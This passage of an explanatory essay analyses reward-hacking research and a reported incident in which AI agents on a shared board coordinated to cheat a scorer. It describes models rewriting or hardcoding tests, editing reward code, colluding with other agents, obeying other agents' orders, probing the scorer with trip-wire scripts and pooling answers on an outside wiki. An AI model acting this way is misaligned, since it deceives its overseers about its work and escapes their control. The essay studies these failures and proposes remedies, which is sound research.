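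The researchers first had models imitate about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, which o4-mini had sometimes done when it couldn't find an answer. The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on new puzzles. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, almost always by rewriting the test so that everything passed.

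Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the cheating models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and showed them only a few of the tests for each problem. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% in a version of that model specialised for coding. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the share was 3% after the imitation stage and 17% after RL, so RL caused most of the spread in that model.

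The method of cheating also changed. On the puzzles the models had overridden the test, whereas on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit the score rather than one technique. That is reasonable, but both methods are ways of cheating on a programming test, so the HumanEval cheating was new only under the narrow definition of an act. Under a broader definition, it was the kind of act that training had rewarded.

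These rates could exaggerate the increase in cheating. The researchers measured cheating as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so the rate would rise even if a model only became worse at honest coding. But for that alone to raise the rate from 4% to 41%, honest passes would have to fall from 96 to about six for every four hacks. Lost ability could explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. An AI judge identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

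*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* tested settings that were further apart. The researchers found that cheating on code increased flattery. They also trained a model to exploit a scoring system through flattery and then gave it coding tasks, where its rate of gaming the tests rose from 4.2% to 28.3%. Learning to flatter doesn't teach a model to write code that fools a test, so the model can't have carried over a technique. However, the researchers had deliberately trained it to find weaknesses in the scoring, and they compared it with the model before that training. A copy with an equal amount of harmless training would have been a better comparison.

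A model can also become better at finding loopholes in general. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models trained with RL to exploit gaps in historical sets of rules. On fictional rules, the best of these models found more than 67% of the planted loopholes, compared with 52% for a model trained directly on fictional rules. The historical rules were more realistic and had loopholes that interacted, which may have made them better practice. This is transfer of a skill rather than a new kind of misconduct, because the models did in the test what training had rewarded.

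Research on models' internal activity gives some idea of what different hacks share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses steering, which adds or removes a chosen pattern in a model's activity while it works. Patterns that reduced cheating on impossible coding tasks also reduced it on 309 non-coding tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, though the researchers first had to readjust the strength of the steering on 91 other examples.

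They also steered a model while it wrote short stories in which the main character had something to lose by answering a question honestly. Steering towards reward hacking generally made the characters lie more. A lie in a story doesn't help the model pass a test, so this overlap between cheating and dishonesty fits the character view better than a purely strategic account. But steering shows only that the two share some internal activity, not that rewarding one will noticeably increase the other.

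### Models that resisted

Models don't always learn to cheat, even when the reward allows it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with RL on the number puzzle without the imitation stage. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle. Those six may have rarely tried a hack, which would have left little cheating for RL to reinforce.

Llama-3.1-8B is a more informative exception because it had imitated the solutions that included hacks. It still almost never cheated during RL, although other models of its size learned to. Two smaller models cheated on fewer than 20% of puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training could explain this, but they didn't test it.

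A further experiment on three small models varied the share of hacks among 2,000 otherwise honest examples. Models that had imitated more hacks generally began cheating earlier. One reached a cheating rate of about 80% whether hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of its examples, but the other two levelled off at a lower rate when the share was 5%. Resistance can therefore depend on how much cheating a model has seen, so a null result with few hacks may not hold with more.

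These null results are about whether models learn to cheat, not how far the cheating spreads once learned. The HumanEval figures come only from three models that had already learned to cheat, so they don't show how far cheating would spread in a typical model. OpenAI's cheating o3-mini models remain a good example of a null result about spread, since they scored 0% on a test of broad misconduct. The UK AI Security Institute's models also cheated consistently without becoming consistently misaligned.

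| Experiment | What training rewarded | What appeared without reward | Rate | Baseline | Closeness of the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Flattery, then false checklists | Editing the reward code | 0.14% | 0 in 100,000 | Medium |
| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Passing a puzzle's test, even by rewriting it | Writing visible answers into other code | 38% | 3% | Close |
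| Khalifa and colleagues, coding model | The same | The same | 41% | 4% | Close |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Hacks in coding tasks | Hacks on new tasks with contradictory tests | 38% | 3% | Close |
| *Adversarial Reward Auditing* | Flattery | Gaming code tests | 28.3% | 4.2% | Distant |
| *Adversarial Reward Auditing* | Gaming code tests | Flattery | 58.7% | 36.2% | Distant |
| Wang and colleagues | Cheating on programming tasks | Broad misconduct | 0% | 0% | Distant |

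The closeness ratings are rough judgements. Closer settings tend to show more spread, but the two results with flattery don't fit that pattern well. The difficulty of the act also affects the rate. Writing a known answer into a program takes one line, whereas tampering with the reward meant finding the right file, understanding it and changing it without an error. Hubinger recalled that the models tried to edit the reward more often than they succeeded, and he thought newer models were much better at such work. The 0.14% rate may therefore reflect Claude 2's ability as much as its inclination.

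These experiments all concern cheating and related dishonesty. They can't show whether persistence and unauthorised cooperation, the habits that made the July attack so large, would spread at similar rates.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting reduces the spread by changing the instructions a model sees during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied it to models that learned from written examples:

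1. They took a set of examples that taught something useful but also something undesirable, such as Python solutions that worked only for the visible test.
2. They added an instruction to each prompt that asked for the bad part, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They left the solutions unchanged.
3. They trained the model on the altered examples.
4. They removed the instruction and tested the model with ordinary prompts.

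A small Qwen model trained this way wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. Every training example was a hack, but with two of the four instructions tested, the model still did better than before training, presumably because the examples taught it to follow requests and write valid Python. The content of the instruction mattered, since unrelated instructions, such as a request not to use another programming language, worked much less well.

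Wichers and colleagues got similar results with flattery, abusive replies on a discussion site, and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But the method could be sensitive to wording. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery far more than the same instruction beginning with "Respond".

Tan and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, give a simpler demonstration. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals.

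They used the same approach on three sets of examples that normally cause broad misconduct, including the one from *School of Reward Hacks*, with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, the models still showed the narrow habit they had learned, but the broad misconduct had almost disappeared. In Wichers and colleagues' experiment, the instruction described the hack rather than a bad character, and the model cheated less.

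Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising, which could reduce what a model learns from them. In a simple case, where a model learns by imitation to choose between two options, each example pushes it towards the demonstrated option by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it already gives that option. If the examples show cheating and the model would cheat 1% of the time, 1 − *p* is 0.99. If an instruction raises that probability to 90%, 1 − *p* falls to 0.1, so there is much less change to spread to other settings.

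This predicts that an instruction which makes the original model misbehave more should also protect it better. Wichers and colleagues found this relationship in four of the five cases they tested, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It isn't the whole explanation, because some instructions that produced a lot of flattery protected poorly, and the instructions that worked on the small Qwen model hadn't made it cheat at all beforehand.

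Both 2025 papers tested only imitation, but July's agents had learned through RL. Khalifa and colleagues later tried inoculation during RL on the number puzzle, and it nearly eliminated cheating once they removed the instruction. But the model's honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. One possible reason is that the model, when permitted to cheat, cheated and passed on nearly every attempt, which would leave almost no differences in score to learn from. Anthropic's production study and Jose and Stastny's replication also found less spread after inoculation in RL, but the UK institute's experiments did not.

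If a model can learn a hack without starting to cheat elsewhere, then the rewarded acts alone don't determine what it will do in other situations. Two developers could reward the same hacks and still get models that behave very differently, because one developer's instructions allowed the hacks and the other's warned against them. An investigation of the July attack would therefore need the instructions from each rewarded run as well as its actions and score.

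The misconduct may only be hidden, as with Dubiński and colleagues' models. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still show broad misconduct when given the harmless system prompt "You write secure code". Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they examined more willing to misbehave when asked. Their early results also suggested that the protection might weaken with longer training.

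### Penalties and rewards for honest failure

Penalising the hack is a more direct remedy. Khalifa and colleagues gave a correct solution a score of 1, a failed one 0, and a hack 1 minus a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Larger penalties worked better, and the model kept improving at the puzzle. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a harder set of problems. This was another partial repair, because 15% is still five times the original model's rate. Removing the hacks from the examples before training worked better on the puzzles, keeping cheating near zero throughout RL.

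Even with the largest penalty, a hack scored 0.25 and an honest failure scored 0. This matters little on a puzzle the model can solve, because a correct solution scores higher than either. On an impossible task, the penalty may have no effect, because the researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization, which adjusts for the scale of the scores. If one of four attempts cheats for 0.25 and the others score 0, the cheating attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, the same as it would with a full score of 1.

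Rewarding the model for honestly reporting that a task can't be done would give it something better to learn than cheating. Suppose such a report scores 0.5 and one of the three failed attempts reports the problem. The report then has an advantage of about +1.5, and the hack's advantage falls to +0.3. If two attempts report the problem, one cheats and one simply fails, the hack's advantage becomes −0.3, and training starts to discourage the hack.

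But rewarding reports of failure could also teach a model to give up. If a solution scores 1 and any report of failure scores 0.5, a model does better to report failure whenever its chance of success is below 50%. A developer could avoid this by planting tasks that it knows are impossible and rewarding reports only on those. If a model estimated a 20% chance that a task was impossible, its expected score for reporting failure would then be only 0.1, and it would usually do better to keep working.

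The available measurements cover only parts of this idea. In *ImpossibleBench*, giving models a way to report a contradiction could greatly reduce cheating, but they had this option at test time and weren't rewarded for using it in training. The result suggests that some models cheat partly because they have no acceptable way to stop. It doesn't show whether a model rewarded for stopping in training would also stop on a different kind of task.

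IBM Research's self-grading models learned to claim success when audits were rare, so a developer that rewards models for honest reports would have to check those reports often enough that a false one doesn't earn more reward than an honest one.

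## Why some agents gave up their own score to help others

In those experiments, cheating raised the score of the model that cheated. It is much harder to explain by reward why some of the July agents risked failing their own tasks, and sometimes gave them up, so that other agents could learn more about the scorer.

Training on individual scores should discourage agents from giving up their own score to help others. Suppose four copies of a model attempt the same task under Group Relative Policy Optimization, and none can solve it alone. One copy uses up its run discovering something that lets the other three pass. The scores are then 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the helper's advantage is about −1.7 and each of the others gets about +0.6. Training then makes the helper's steps less likely. Without its help, all four would have failed, every advantage would have been zero, and these runs would not have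 changed the model's behavior.

The July runs were evaluations, so their scores changed no weights. But the agents' willingness to help must have come from somewhere.

### Trip-wires and "permadeath"

METR calls these acts "self-risking experiments". Agent 49903 proposed one kind, the trip-wire. Agents wanted to see how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent submitted its answer, when that agent's run was over. Agent 49903 realised that an agent could attach a script to the file that held its flag. When the scorer read the file, the script would send a message to the board. The agent that set the trip-wire would never see the message, and a faulty script could stop the scorer and cause that agent to fail its task.

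Several agents near the end of their budgets quickly tried the idea. One reasoned that the result was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." Later, the coordinator that had organised much of the board's early work told other agents to recruit volunteers, mainly from those with little budget left.

Agent 49903 itself withdrew. Near the end of its run, it prepared a more ambitious trip-wire that would also test a new way to cheat, but it deleted the script minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the new method would help only if the flag it had already computed failed, which it gave a 5% chance or less, while the risk of ruining its task might be over 20%.

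An agent called EARLY agreed to sacrifice its run for an experiment, even though it still had a very large budget and worried that ending the run would forfeit its chance of passing. Other agents had told it to go ahead, and it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators could not determine how the experiment went.

Other volunteers tried to shut down their own target programs to see whether the system would replace them with the easier versions that agents had built. If it didn't, the volunteer would have no target left to attack and would almost certainly fail. One agent received permission to try this only if it accepted "permadeath", a video-game term for a death that a player can't undo, and it decided to go ahead.

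Another agent, KAM1196A, promised to run a similar experiment because "We should obey collective", then tried to delay it by two hours. A different agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the information could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It decided to keep the promise, though METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

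Some of these experiments ended badly. At another agent's request, agent 53927 tried to make its own workspace crash and restart, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. During an experiment with false command outputs, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, although METR did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

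METR does not report how many agents took such risks or how many refused, so the cases show that sacrifices happened, but not how often an agent would make one when asked.

### How much the agents expected to lose

People who discussed the July attack disagreed about whether these were sacrifices at all, since many of the agents already thought their runs were lost. The expected cost of an experiment to an agent is roughly

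(its chance of passing otherwise) × (the chance that the experiment ruins its run)

Accepting a 50% risk lowers an agent's chance of passing by 15 percentage points if that chance was 30%, but by only one point if it was 2%. Many volunteers were close to the second case because their tasks were impossible, they had little budget left, or they thought the scorer would find an improperly obtained flag in their transcripts.

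That belief about the scorer was false, so some volunteers gave up a much better chance than they realised. But explaining their choices depends on what they believed, and by their own estimates many gave up very little.

Having little score to lose removed one reason to refuse, but it can't fully explain why these agents helped, since they could just as well have stopped working. They took on complicated experiments to benefit others, so they must have had some inclination to help, even if it was too weak to outweigh a good chance of passing.

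Some helpers had already succeeded at their own tasks or thought they still could. The agent that added a trip-wire for the "shared pool" was considering what would happen if its own attempt succeeded. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra said that the agent that checked the computed flag against a real one had solved its own task legitimately. That agent helped others cheat without needing to cheat on its own task, but it probably gave up little by posting the result.

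### Sharing a score in training

Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Cotra that earlier training might have given the agents a shared reward, so that each gained when the others did well. Such a reward could teach an agent to sacrifice its own result. Suppose five agents work on separate tasks, each with a 20% chance of success. If one gives up its own task and instead finds information that raises the other four agents' chances to 40%, the expected number of successes rises from 1 to 1.6.

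| | No sacrifice | One agent sacrifices its chance |
|---|---|---|
| That agent's chance of success | 20% | 0% |
| Each other agent's chance | 20% | 40% |
| Expected successes in the group | 1.0 | 1.6 |

With individual scoring, the sacrifice lowers the agent's expected score from 0.2 to 0, so training discourages it. If every agent instead receives the group's total, the sacrifice raises the agent's expected score from 1.0 to 1.6, so training encourages it.

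More generally, suppose that each of *n* agents has a chance *p* of success, and that one can give up its chance to raise everyone else's by *d*. Shared scoring favours the sacrifice when

(*n* − 1) × *d* > *p*

If five agents each have a 20% chance of success and one gives up its chance, the other four must gain more than five percentage points each for the group's total to rise. With 1,200 agents, about the number on the July board, a gain of 0.02 percentage points each would be enough. An agent trained to maximise a group's total could therefore find a sacrifice worthwhile in a large group even if it helped each of the others only slightly.

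A developer can also mix the two kinds of scoring, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five, a team of agents trained to play the video game Dota 2. A setting called "team spirit" was the weight *w* on the team's average reward, and the agent's own reward had weight 1 − *w*. In the five-agent example, the sacrifice raises the team's average from 0.2 to 0.32 and lowers the agent's own expected reward from 0.2 to 0. The agent's mixed score is 0.32*w* if it makes the sacrifice and 0.2 if it doesn't, so the sacrifice raises its score only if *w* is above 0.625.

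The Dota system shows that OpenAI knew how to use shared rewards, but not that it used them to train the July agents. The company has confirmed that it trains some models to work together on one task, and it attributes their unauthorised messages to that training. It has not said how it scored the agents, which matters because agents that contribute to a single answer have no separate scores to give up. To learn a sacrifice like the one in the example, each agent would have to submit its own answer and be rewarded for the group's total score.

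If OpenAI did train agents this way, training could have rewarded self-sacrifice directly. The July agents would then have learned a useful form of teamwork in training and used it to support cheating in a test that scored them separately. The behavior would have transferred from training even though the reward might have worked exactly as OpenAI intended.

Cotra replied to Patel that the agents' altruism "was not absolute". She thought they would accept a loss to bring the others a large benefit, but not a small one. This fits the group-reward explanation in general, but agent 49903's calculation fits it less well. The agent compared a benefit of at most 5% with a risk of perhaps 20% as if both affected one agent. If there was a 5% chance that its discovery would let 100 other agents pass, the expected gain was five passes, far more than the expected loss of 0.2. An agent that cared only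 about the group's total should have run the experiment. Agent 49903 behaved more like one that gave its own result extra weight, or that was thinking only about itself by then.

### Obedience, loyalty and nothing to lose

Agents could also have made these sacrifices because they had learned to follow orders. A subagent that receives part of a task through OpenAI's collaboration tool often doesn't need to know how its part fits into the whole. If training scores it on the lead agent's result, it may learn to carry out any assignment it finds without considering whether doing so helps the group. It might then also follow a stranger's message, even if this ruined its own task.

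This is plausible because much of the work on the board was assigned, and METR says agents may have taken the assignments as instructions. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, OpenAI found that agents sometimes adopted goals from other agents. EARLY changed its mind after others told it to proceed, and KAM1196A wrote explicitly about obeying. But nobody ordered 49903 to invent the trip-wire, and the first agents to try it seem to have volunteered.

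The two explanations can start from the same training, because scoring a helper by its leader's result is a kind of shared score, but they differ in what the agent learns. An agent that learns to value the group's total should refuse a pointless sacrifice no matter who orders it, while one that learns to obey might accept it and could be much easier for an attacker to manipulate.

The agents may also have learned to sacrifice their scores from human writing, which contains many stories about soldiers, teammates and strangers who give something up for others. Cotra traces the agents' idea of "sacrifice" to this writing, and KAM1196A's appeal to fairness sounds like a person keeping a promise. But a model can learn the language of loyalty without acting on it, and an agent may describe a choice in noble terms when the choice had some other cause. The case for human writing as the source would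 be stronger if the same agents made fewer sacrifices when the requests left out words such as "team" and "collective".

The agents judged that their own chances of success were close to zero, so they may have helped others because they had nothing to lose. Even a weak preference for being useful could lead them to do this, without any special training in teamwork.

| Explanation | When agents should sacrifice more | Cases that fit | Cases that fit poorly |
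|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores | When many others would benefit | KAM1196A weighed the value to many agents | 49903 withdrew despite the possible benefit to others |
| Obedience | When another agent tells them to | EARLY; KAM1196A | The first trip-wires, which no one had ordered |
| Loyalty learned from text | When requests appeal to fairness or the team | KAM1196A appealed to fairness | 49903 compared only probabilities |
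| Nothing left to lose | When their own chance is close to zero | EARLY; the agent that accepted "permadeath" | The agent that added a trip-wire while considering its own success |

No single explanation fits every case. The fourth fits the most, because the agents that took the largest risks mostly thought they had little chance left of passing, while agent 49903, which had some hope of passing, withdrew. But the fourth doesn't explain why the agents wanted to help, so it has to be combined with one of the others.

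An experiment could separate the four explanations by changing one fact at a time. Researchers would give an agent a correct answer it has not yet submitted, then offer it a risky way to help others. They could vary how many agents would benefit, whether a message ordered the agent to help, whether the request used the language of loyalty, and whether the agent's own answer was sure to pass. If the agent helped 100 others much more often than one, even without an order, shared scoring would be the better explanation. Obedience would be the better explanation if an order made a difference but the number of agents did not. The researchers would also need a copy of the model without multi-agent training to test whether that training mattered.

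### What individual reward does to cooperation

Research on smaller models supports the idea that scoring agents individually would not lead them to sacrifice their own scores. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used RL to train several open language models in games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone loses if all players are. The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. The researchers removed the game's name and called the choices A and B so that the models couldn't rely on remembered advice about it.

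They also invented a game in which two players divide coins. In each round, one player values a coin at 10 points and the other at 1, and neither knows at first who has the higher value. The players exchange messages and then propose a division. With ten coins, giving them all to the player who values them more would yield a combined 100 points, and an even split would yield 55. Each player has the higher value about half the time, so over many rounds both do best if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more.

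The models tended to cooperate at first, but RL on their own rewards made them greedy in all three games, even though the same weights played both sides. Being copies of one model was evidently not enough to make agents care about each other's scores.

Training can produce cooperation if it takes the other player into account. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, which adjusts each agent's training to reflect the other's advantages as well as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors. In the coin game, they learned to cooperate while protecting themselves against greedy players. This conditional cooperation benefits an agent in later rounds, but a July agent whose run was about to end could not expect that benefit.

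Piche and colleagues also define a version of the training in which each agent's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. The group-reward explanation can only be right if the agents were scored this way.

The result applies only partly to July, because RL made the models greedy in games that rewarded selfishness. Most coding and mathematics training gives an agent no opportunity to gain at another's expense, so it might leave intact the cooperative tendencies the agent learned from human text. An agent could then cheat ruthlessly and still be generous to other agents, even if its training never used a shared score.

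### Anthropic's groups of agents

If human text and general ability were enough to produce the July cooperation, other companies' agents should cooperate just as readily. Anthropic tested groups of its Claude models and found very uneven results. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one success, in which 45 agents shared a forum while searching 15 software projects for security flaws. They built tools, specialised and found 266 flaws. Agents working separately found 21, but they used about a quarter as much computation and had to search within assigned areas. In those areas, the two methods were about equally efficient.

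Cooperation was harder when agents depended on each other's work. When groups of up to 80 agents built a fantasy game together, two older models often wrote conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview, mostly avoided conflict by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and combined most of its changes successfully.

Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward. In a pricing game, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They cooperated because it raised each agent's profit, so none of them gave up any of their own score to help the others.

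The closest parallel to the July sacrifices came from the experiment in which Anthropic told agents to convert one codebase to different programming languages. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents held a contest between their versions, and the losers accepted the result and gave up what their users had asked for. However, they might also have ended up with nothing if they had kept fighting.

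Anthropic concluded that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from the good behaviour of individual agents. This makes it more likely that OpenAI's multi-agent training contributed to the July cooperation. But the comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic told its pricing agents to maximise their own profits and gave its coding agents incompatible goals, whereas a July agent could pass without lowering another's score. Anthropic also didn't test whether an agent would risk failing its own task to help hundreds of others.

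OpenAI's agents had shared information in at least one other setting. Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. In mid-June, during a task that required looking things up on the web, the agents had used the wiki to ask for answers and pool their results. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. The incident suggests that the agents' cooperation extended beyond ExploitGym, though sharing an answer is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a task.

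### Google DeepMind's mathematics agents

Agents in a group can also resist their peers. Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro a shared set of 71 mathematics problems. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that cheats would receive no credit. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read every successful submission in a shared library. About an hour in, when the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker. Within 27 minutes, agents had used the trick to get past the checker on the other 34.

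Only a minority took part. The researchers classed 9% of the agents as exploiters and 5% as converts, which hesitated and then cheated. Another 24% objected, and the remaining 62% never noticed the trick. Of the 38 agents that knew about it, 24 (63%) opposed it. In July, by contrast, more than 90% of the agents that had already spent hours on the board joined the attack.

The scoring may explain part of the difference. A solved problem disappeared from DeepMind's shared pool, so an agent that cheated took an opportunity from honest ones. Some of the converts gave this as a reason to start cheating themselves. The July agents had separate tasks and didn't compete, so they lost little by passing on a method and harmed none of their peers. DeepMind also gave its agents an official place to report problems, although nobody was monitoring it at the time.

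One objector, prover-beta, reported the cheating and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the contest was fair again. It may have given up part of its own score for the sake of a rule. As with the July volunteers, this is unclear, because the cheats finished the remaining problems so quickly that prover-beta may have had none left to solve. But rewarding agents with a shared score for solved problems would not have taught them to boycott those problems, since refusing to work can only lower the total. The refusal more likely came from the instructions against cheating or from ideas of fairness that the model had learned elsewhere.
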